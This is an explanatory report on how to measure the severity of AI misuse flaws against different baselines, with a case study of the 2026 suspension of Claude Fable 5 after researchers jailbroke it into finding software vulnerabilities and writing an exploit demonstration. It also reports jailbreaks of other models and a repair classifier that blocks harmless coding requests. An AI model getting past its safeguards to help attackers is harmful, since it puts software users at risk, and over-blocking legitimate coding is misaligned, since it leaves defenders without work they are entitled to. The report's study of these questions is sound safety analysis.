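# Counterfactual baselines for judging how severe a model's misuse vulnerability is

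## What it means to measure a flaw's severity against a baseline

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models try to stop people from using them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons. When someone gets past these defences, the developer, and sometimes a government, has to decide how serious the failure is, and therefore how fast to fix it, whom to tell and, in an extreme case, whether to switch the model off. Much of the answer depends on what attackers could have done anyway. The failure adds little danger if they could find the same help in a library, but may add a great deal if they could find it nowhere else. The situation without the failure is called the baseline, and the people who judge these failures disagree about which baseline to use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for instance, defends the developer's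 own suspended model, Claude Fable 5, partly by arguing that less capable models could do what a disputed bypass had got it to do.

### Models, safeguards and jailbreaks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts a British government definition that covers systems able to "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

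A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many frontier developers keep their weights private and let customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. According to a report on open weights by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, users can then run the model on their own hardware, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and share the altered copy. The developer cannot withdraw access or see what people do with the model.

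Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a model that customers use over the internet. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. The developer also checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report holes in the safeguards.

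A misuse vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that lets a user obtain harmful help the developer meant to block. One kind is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor one reaches only requests that the developer blocks as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks some specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. Clymer and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it can turn any question into a prompt that the model answers just as it would with no restrictions. A technique that unlocks many tasks but makes the answers worse would therefore be universal by Anthropic's description but not by theirs.

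### Severity, likelihood and risk

Koessler and colleagues follow a usage in which risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, meaning its size in deaths, dollars or some other unit. The severity of a flaw is a looser idea, because a flaw does no damage until somebody uses it. The security industry has an agreed standard for ordinary software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but there are only proposals for jailbreaks. One is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic published as a draft in July 2026. It ties severity to the capabilities that attackers "would not otherwise have had", which already implies a baseline. But two of its four component scores concern how easily an attacker can find the technique and turn it into a working attack, which bears more on likelihood than on the size of the damage. This kind of severity rating is therefore closer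 to a rough estimate of risk than to a measure of the harm's size alone.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the NTIA report define marginal risk more narrowly, using the term only for the risk that open release adds over closed models and other technologies. Only the broader definition works for a flaw in a closed model.

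### Uplift under three baselines

Uplift is the gain that a flaw gives an attacker over a stated baseline. In its simplest form it is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the flaw − success rate under the baseline

Under the no-AI baseline, the attacker has the internet, books and ordinary software but no modern AI model. The open-weight baseline adds the best models whose weights anyone can download. The peer baseline adds other companies' frontier models. It must also specify the state of their safeguards, because a rival model is a good alternative if the attacker can get past its safeguards in an afternoon, but not if it reliably refuses.

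An invented example shows how much a flaw's measured severity depends on the choice of baseline. An attacker completes a harmful task 10% of the time with the internet alone, 30% with the best open-weight model, 45% with the most easily bypassed rival model, and 50% with the flawed model.

| Baseline | Success without the flaw | Success with the flaw | Uplift | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
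| No-AI | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5 times |
| Open-weight | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 1.7 times |
| Peer | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 1.1 times |

The flaw and the attacker's absolute chance of success are the same in every row. Someone who wants the flaw to look serious will quote the top row, while a developer who wants to keep selling the product has a reason to quote the bottom one.

Ratios give a different impression from percentage points. "Five times more likely" sounds alarming, but it can describe a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% as well as one from 10% to 50%. A rise from 50% to 55% is only "1.1 times", which sounds negligible, but it means 50 more successful attacks per thousand attempts. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.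 Percentage points are the safer unit, as long as the baseline rate is reported with them.

Uplift can also change while the flaw stays the same. If a new open-weight model brought the attacker to 50%, the uplift in the middle row would fall to zero. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious software vulnerability. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would rate as serious on the CJS scale. The same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

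Besides these three baselines, Williams and colleagues list human performance on the task and the company's own previous model. The workshop abstract *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes a coarser distinction between a world with roughly 2023-level technology and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which of the two they meant. When an uplift figure is reported without a baseline, readers can't tell which row of the table it belongs to.

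### The same model with its safeguards working

Testers also often compare the jailbroken model with the same model with its safeguards intact. For example, the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on pairs of prompts, one plain and one carrying an attack, across eleven hazard categories. It calls the plain prompt the baseline, which can be confusing because the comparison covers only the model's behaviour and not the attacker's alternatives.

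Suppose the attacker in the example succeeds 12% of the time when all the model's refusals hold, since the model still helps with the innocent parts of the task. Against that baseline, the jailbreak adds 38 percentage points. This difference measures how much the safeguards were reducing the attacker's success, which helps the developer decide what to repair. But if the attacker would otherwise have used the bypassed rival, the jailbreak adds only 5 points.

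Researchers at Anthropic used this reference point to evaluate their own company's safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They imagined a scientific project in which every step must succeed. Someone using the model without safeguards completes each step 95% of the time. With safeguards on, and based on their best tester's results, the user gets equally detailed help 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the help has half the detail, and the chance of completing the step drops to 50%. The average chance of completing a step is then 77%. At those rates, the chance of finishing a 50-step project falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million, a drop that the researchers put at five orders of magnitude. They call the calculation illustrative, and its result depends mostly on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. Even if the result is accurate, it measures only the effect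 of what the safeguards withhold, and a user who could get the same help from another company's model would lose very little.

### From one attacker to many

A single success rate hides the fact that attackers differ. A novice may have nothing better than a search engine, while a state's hacking team has its own tools and staff. Each type therefore needs its own subtraction, weighted by how many such attackers there are and how much damage each success does:

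added harm = sum over attacker types of (number of attackers × uplift for that type × loss per success)

In a hypothetical case, 100 novices with the success rates above (10, 30, 45 and 50%) each make one attempt and cause $1 million of damage if they succeed. Two state teams also make one attempt each and cause $500 million of damage per success. They succeed 85% of the time with their own tools, 85% with an open-weight model, 86% with the rival and 87% with the flawed model. Against the no-AI baseline, the novices add $40 million of expected harm and the state teams add $20 million. Against the open-weight baseline, each group adds $20 million. Against the peer baseline, the novices add $5 million and the state teams add $10 million. Switching from the no-AI baseline to the peer baseline therefore cuts the total from $60 million to $15 million and makes the state teams, rather than the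 novices, the developer's main concern. The state teams' share depends on differences of one or two percentage points, which would be very hard to measure.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give a fuller version of this calculation. They multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. For cyberattacks, they take their attacker types from a five-level classification by the research organisation RAND, which runs from amateur hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. They first estimate every quantity for a world with little or no AI, and then ask experts how a given level of AI capability would change it. This order helps because historical attack rates and incident reports can anchor the baseline figures, whereas the figures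 with AI rest largely on expert judgement informed by test scores.

Keeping the number of attackers separate matters because a flaw can increase it. If news of the jailbreak led 20 more novices to try when they would otherwise have done nothing, they would add $10 million of expected harm at a 50% success rate. The simpler formula leaves out this harm because it treats the number of attackers as fixed. The added harm is twice what that formula assigns to all the novices under the peer baseline.

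### What a success rate leaves out

Attackers also care about how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues build this into their definition of uplift, which is the risk with the AI assistant available minus the risk with none. They calculate each risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D the damage per success, p(t) the chance of success for someone who invests time t, and f(t) the distribution of how much time people are willing to invest. (Their printed equation for the no-AI case uses the success curve of the unsafeguarded model, apparently by mistake, since they define a separate no-AI curve.)

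This risk model treats safeguards as delay. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 harmful requests and can make five a day. With an unrestricted model, the attacker has all the answers in 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 50, and anyone who would have given up on day 40 never reaches it. A good universal jailbreak removes most of the 30 days. The authors also convert account bans into lost time. They assume that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long a project takes, and they acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false.

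Speed can matter more than the success rate. Suppose the bypassed rival allows one attempt a month with a 45% chance of success, and the flawed model allows four with a 50% chance each. The uplift per attempt is still 5 percentage points, but the attacker's expected successes more than quadruple, from 0.45 a month to 2. Murray and colleagues separate gains in the quality of attacks from gains in their quantity largely for this reason.

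The open-weight comparison in particular depends on an attacker's money, skill and fear of getting caught. Running the best open-weight model may take expensive hardware and some technical skill. A novice with neither can't achieve the 30% and realistically has an alternative nearer 10%, so the flaw helps them more than the table suggests. But nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. An attacker who fears a ban or a report to the police might prefer a private 30% to a monitored 50%, in which case the flaw is worth less than 20 points to them. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) allows for some of this by treating added risk as minimal only where the same capabilities are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

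The 45% in the peer row also holds only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues note that a rival's weakly protected model is a substitute only if attackers know about it and can switch to it easily. They also suspect that two such models would be more useful together than separately. If the attacker in the example could reach 60% by using both models, the flaw would add 15 percentage points for someone who already had the rival's model, three times the figure in the table.

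## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 after learning of a jailbreak. Anthropic's main defence was its comparison with weaker models.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went to the general public with much stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for helping defenders find and fix vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model, and above all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. At worst, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give any customer the abilities of Mythos 5.

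Anthropic had warned at launch that it could probably not make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. SC Media reported that outsiders had made about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty and found no universal jailbreak, though they found two that worked on specific, simpler tasks.

Researchers at Amazon then found another way past the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak the same day, but also stressed that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models worried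 him. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

On June 12, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. US export rules treat giving a foreigner inside the country access to a technology as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone.

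On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. A day later, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), some agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency (NSA) had yet to agree. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls and gave no criteria for doing so.

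### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The rest of the government's reasoning comes from later remarks and unnamed officials.

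David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account. According to Nolan (2026) in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks's account is compatible with Anthropic's complaint, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

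One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official was arguing about the capability of the underlying model, whereas Anthropic was arguing about what users had obtained despite the safeguards. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reported that the White House had the NSA check Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded users could strip the safeguards away. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion within the government that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence supported it. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

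S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on a phone call. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre for AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

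The order also covered Mythos 5, which a hole in Fable 5's safeguards doesn't explain, so Kessler's word "dissemination" may matter. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had already angered officials by then, when it extended Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond a government-approved list. The jailbreak may therefore have been only part of the reason for the order.

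Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 for the technical evaluations behind the decision. Their letter, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. The government does not seem to have published those evaluations, the NSA's reported check, or any comparison of its own between Fable 5 and other models. Amazon's report also seems to have stayed private. Outsiders therefore know about the finding mainly through Anthropic and one expert it consulted.

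### What Anthropic compared

Anthropic described two tests when it announced Fable 5's return. In the first, it checked whether less capable models could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It found that many could, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the second, it checked whether other models could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Every model it tried could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

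| Model | Named as finding the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration | Comparison it stands for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Peer baseline |
| GPT-5.4 | No | Yes | Peer baseline |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes | Open-weight baseline, if its weights are public |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's own weaker models |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | No | Yes | Anthropic's own weaker models |

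A "no" in the second column means only that Anthropic didn't name the model. The Claude and GPT models in the table are closed, so the evidence for the open-weight baseline comes only from Kimi K2.7. That model is probably open-weight, because Moonshot AI published the weights of the original Kimi K2 in 2025, but Anthropic does not describe it that way.

An attacker could use the five Claude models, but they matter less to the comparison because Anthropic controls them and could tighten their safeguards too. Only the GPT models and Kimi K2.7 are alternatives that Anthropic could not have withdrawn or restricted.

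The rivals' safeguards matter too. On June 12 Anthropic wrote that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass, which is about as favourable to its case as a comparison can be. It did not say whether the same was true of the exploit demonstration. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, so the omission may not matter much for that model.

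Neither test produced a success rate. If Fable 5 found a vulnerability in nine of ten attempts and Haiku 4.5 in one of ten, both could find it, but an attacker would much prefer Fable 5. Anthropic also didn't report how many attempts each model had, or whether the testers pointed the models to the faulty part of the code. Such hints can make a weak model look more useful than it would be to an attacker who doesn't know where the fault is.

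### Ordinary defensive work

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen the report. She concluded that Fable 5 had found faults in code, repaired them and tested the repairs, which defenders need it to do every day. In her view, Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse at defence.

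Her account adds that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities themselves, a detail Anthropic left out. Attackers can already look up the catalogued vulnerabilities, and the planted ones don't exist in real software. The outputs were therefore close to harmless, though the technique might not be harmless when used on other code.

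Moussouris also denied that this was a bypass at all, but Anthropic accepts that its safeguards were supposed to block the behaviour, as one of many probably harmless requests that they stop as a precaution. Work described as defensive can also be valuable to attackers, since both sides can use a list of holes in a program. More than 80 security executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, but Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signers had not read the report. Their letter is therefore weak evidence about this jailbreak, though it is good evidence of what experts thought of existing models.

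Anthropic says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new versions of the safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this, and it was announcing its product's return at the time. Even if it reported CAISI's view accurately, that view concerns the safeguards as a whole. It makes a much worse jailbreak seem less likely, but it doesn't show how far Amazon's technique could go.

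### What the technique could have unlocked

Anthropic's tests compared outputs. The severity of a jailbreak depends on everything that the technique can unlock, which may be a larger set. Let S be the tasks shown in the report, U all the tasks that the technique unlocks in Fable 5, and B the tasks that attackers can already do with other models. Anthropic's evidence supports

S ⊆ B

meaning that every task in the report was already within attackers' reach. To conclude that the technique gives attackers nothing new, one needs

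U ⊆ B

The first statement doesn't imply the second, because S is only part of U. Someone who opens a broom cupboard with a key they found has taken nothing of value, but the building's owner would still want to know which other doors the key opens.

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards aim to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find, and that it regards easier ones as low-risk. But a classifier often has to decide before anyone knows how hard a vulnerability is to find, so a technique that gets a search for easy vulnerabilities past the classifier might also work on code that contains a hard one. Researchers who used only catalogued and planted vulnerabilities might never have noticed this. This is speculation, but Anthropic could have checked it fairly easily.

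The check would start with tasks that Mythos 5 can do but Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 cannot. Testers would then try those tasks on Fable 5, using Amazon's technique and its obvious variants. If Fable 5 succeeded about as often as Mythos 5, the jailbreak would be serious even if the original report was unremarkable. If Fable 5 failed nearly every time, Anthropic's position would be much stronger. CNAS recommends a similar process, in which CAISI and the NSA would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry.

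Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", and it classes this and every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor. The pre-launch results give the claim some support, since Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on complex, realistic tasks. But "did not expose" describes what happened in Amazon's tests, and Anthropic's announcement does not mention trying the technique on harder problems. Anthropic also had a large financial stake in the answer. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it had filed to sell shares to the public, and its best product was offline. Amazon, by contrast, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal, which makes its concern more credible, although Jassy may not have expected the government to react as it did.

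The government's inference also has a gap. Officials took one bypass as a sign that worse ones were coming, but Anthropic had argued on June 12 that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If so, finding one is weak evidence that a model is poorly protected. Suppose researchers find a narrow jailbreak within a week of release in 99% of poorly protected models and 90% of well-protected ones. An official who had put the chance of poor protection at 20% should raise it only to about 22% after such a discovery.

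The documentation that Anthropic published with the model gave officials a better reason for concern. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported there that UK AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. Anthropic maintained on June 12 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so this one presumably had limits. Still, it suggests that a skilled team could get further than Amazon's researchers did. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that Fable 5 could pose foreseeable risks to national security if users can easily jailbreak its safeguards. Amazon's report, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, doesn't establish that users can easily do this.

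### How each baseline rates the finding

The ratings below cover only the tasks in Amazon's report. They are rough judgements, since nobody has published success rates.

| Comparison | Rating of what the report showed | Main gap in the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-AI baseline | Some uplift, mostly in speed and mostly for novices | No reported test against people working without AI |
| Open-weight baseline | Close to zero, if Kimi K2.7's weights are public | One model, with no success rate |
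| Peer baseline | Close to zero | No success rates, and rivals' safeguards only partly specified |
| Fable 5 with its safeguards working | A clear failure, though of a precautionary block | How much further the technique reaches |

The no-AI rating is the least certain, because a skilled attacker can look up a catalogued vulnerability and write a demonstration without help, while a novice might never manage to write one. Anthropic relied on the peer and open-weight ratings, and its later CJS scale uses the same kind of comparison.

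The official who spoke of the bar set by Mythos used none of these comparisons and was closer to judging absolute risk. On this view, the danger is offering the public a Mythos-level model with safeguards that sometimes fail. Even a trivial jailbreak can then justify action, because what it suggests about the safeguards matters far more than the outputs it produces. Evidence about how broadly the technique works would address this concern, but evidence that GPT-5.5 can find the same vulnerabilities does not.

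The repair raises the same issue because when the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the demonstration. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it, an attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers obtained has lost almost nothing. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the new safeguards hinder defenders by pushing routine coding and debugging onto a weaker model. If the technique could never have given access to abilities beyond Opus 4.8's, the repair added very little security to justify this burden. If it could have given access to abilities that only Mythos 5 has, the repair may have been well worth making, for a reason that Anthropic's comparison would not have captured.

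## The case for comparing with a world without AI

Anthropic defended Fable 5 by pointing to other models that could do the same things. Supporters of the no-AI baseline would answer that those models also add to the danger. People whose hospital closes after a ransomware attack care whether AI made the attack more likely, and care little which company's model the attackers used or how many similar ones were on sale. On this view, the public mainly wants to know how much danger AI has added in total, and people can track that total only if the baseline stays fixed.

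This total is not the same as absolute risk. Criminals attacked hospitals before modern AI existed, and the no-AI baseline subtracts those attacks. If s₀ is an attacker's chance of success without AI, and sₙ is the chance once n models are available, then

sₙ − s₀ = (s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)

Comparing a new model with a world without AI measures the total help that AI gives attackers. A developer that instead compares the model with the best one already available measures only what the new model adds, which can stay small with each release while the total keeps growing.

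### How small increases accumulate

Alaga and Chen make the main argument in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, which they wrote for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. Spelled out step by step, it runs like this:

1. Developers decide whether to release a model partly by asking how much risk it adds to a baseline.
2. Under a post-AI baseline, they compare it with the most dangerous models already available.
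3. Each release of a more dangerous model therefore raises the baseline for the next one.
4. Developers treat a small enough increase as acceptable.
5. Small increases add up.

So every model can pass its own test while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose an attacker succeeds 10% of the time without AI, and developers release ten models in turn, each of which adds another 4 percentage points to the success rate. Suppose also that a rule requires stronger safeguards only if a model adds at least 5 points over the previous one.

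| Model | Attacker's success | Increase over previous model | Increase over no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2nd | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 5th | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 10th | 50% | 4 points | 40 points |

The attacker becomes five times as likely to succeed, but the rule never triggers. A jailbreak of the tenth model would look minor too, because it gives attackers only 4 points more than they could get from the ninth.

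The result depends on how developers divide their progress into releases. If they had delivered the same 40 points in four releases of 10 points each, the rule would have triggered every time. A developer could therefore avoid the alarm by releasing more often, without making anything safer.

Small steps are also hard to measure. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power), a study needs about 1,000 attempts in each group to detect a rise from 10% to 14%, but only about 20 to detect a rise from 10% to 50%. A study with a few dozen participants would probably miss each of the ten steps but detect their combined effect. This is a practical reason to prefer the no-AI baseline, whatever one thinks the public cares about.

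If the rule allows a percentage increase instead of a fixed number of points, risk can compound. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce exponential growth in the overall risk from AI. For example, if each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, eight models could more than double it.

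A moving baseline does not always let risk accumulate. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that prevents this by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones. But a new railway signalling system usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model adds to what attackers already have. A rule that permitted no increase in risk would also block nearly every more capable model, so developers are unlikely to adopt one.

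Williams and colleagues report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, has also warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the concern but cites Alaga and Chen for it, so it adds little independent support. The argument shows that current rules could miss a large increase in risk, but nobody seems to have measured the actual increase across a real series of models.

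### What developers' policies compare with

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR. The inconsistency that Alaga and Chen found in such policies can occur within a single document, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For biological and chemical weapons, the framework's test is whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021". Anterola, Ball and colleagues point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) that the framework specifies no comparison for cyberattacks.

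| Policy | What it compares a model with | Closest baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Tools available in 2021 | No-AI |
| OpenAI, cyber | Nothing stated | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | A world without generative AI | No-AI |
| Microsoft | Other available tools and information, including current open-weight models | Open-weight |
| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools | Unclear, since existing tools may include AI |

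The cyber rows follow Anterola and colleagues' classification, and the Microsoft and Amazon rows follow Williams and colleagues' summaries of policies from February 2025. Two companies could test equally dangerous models, report the results honestly and reach opposite conclusions if only one of them subtracts what open-weight models can do.

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take a sentence, but reducing aggregate risk is much harder because no developer can do it alone and somebody first has to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

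### Separating harm with and without AI

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds, which every developer could share, for when the added risk calls for stronger safeguards. They did the work in SPAR, a research programme outside the AI companies. For misuse, they build on the method of Murray and colleagues and on its application to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They calculate the expected yearly harm from each attack pathway, such as phishing or ransomware, with and without AI, and add up the differences.

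The phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion a year. It also assumes that a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, leads to 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the extra attempts succeed. Those extra attempts add $19.2 billion of harm. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, it would add another $16 billion.

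The following totals are summed across ten pathways for a model that anyone can use over the internet. The three levels are based on a test in which a model tries to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

| Model's level | Added harm per year over no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5 (completed it in 2 of 10 trials) | $55.9 billion |
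| Mythos Preview (completed it in 6 of 10 trials) | $67.9 billion |

A model at Mythos Preview's level adds $67.9 billion a year in harm compared with no AI, but only $12 billion compared with GPT-5.5. Most of the larger figure comes from phishing, ordinary malware and similar attacks by less skilled criminals, for which the calculation assigns the same harm to all three model levels.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The researchers chose the inputs and made the pathways add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage. The true damage could plausibly be from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figures also leave out AI's help to defenders. If defenders' use of AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the less skilled attackers, the $67.9 billion would fall to $30.7 billion. The public presumably cares about net harm, so a no-AI comparison should also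 count the benefits to defence.

Under their proposed cyber threshold, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed test setup and a budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). They fix the budget because models get further with more tokens. No model had completed the attack before 2026, but GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both have since. The threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. It also makes no reference to other models, so it stays the same when competitors improve.

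The researchers state the rule in terms of the lower end of a confidence interval so that one lucky run won't trigger it. With the type of interval they chose, however, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten trials gives a lower end of about 0.25%, which is enough to trigger the rule. A minimum completion rate, or a requirement of several successes, would serve their purpose better.

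They sketch a possible threshold for biology but don't set a working one. Simulations would have to show that AI multiplies the chance of a successful attack by more than a preset figure, perhaps two, at the 90th percentile of the results. The increase would also have to come from stages that require materials or hands-on skill, because models already give nearly as much help as they can with finding information. Nobody has yet produced the expert estimates this calculation needs.

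Even good estimates would be hard to trust, because sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is no success rate to check them against. Suppose experts estimate that an attacker with AI has a 0.2% chance of success. If the chance without AI is 0.1%, AI has doubled it, but if it is 0.01%, AI has multiplied it by twenty. The increase in percentage points varies much less, from 0.1 to 0.19, so a threshold in percentage points would depend less on a baseline that nobody can verify.

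### What fixing one flaw achieves

The no-AI baseline can overstate the benefit of fixing a single flaw. In the example from the first section, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time without AI, 30% with an open-weight model, 45% with a bypassed rival and 50% with the flawed model. The flaw therefore scores 40 points against the no-AI baseline. But if the developer fixes it, the attacker switches to the rival and still succeeds 45% of the time, so the fix lowers the success rate by only 5 points, an eighth of the flaw's score.

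The no-AI baseline can put repairs in the wrong order. Suppose a second flaw helps with a different task, for which every other model is useless, and raises success from 10% to 25%. The baseline gives the two flaws 40 and 15 points, so the developer would start with the first, even though repairing it lowers success by only 5 points and repairing the second lowers it by 15. If the tasks are equally harmful, the developer should repair the second flaw first.

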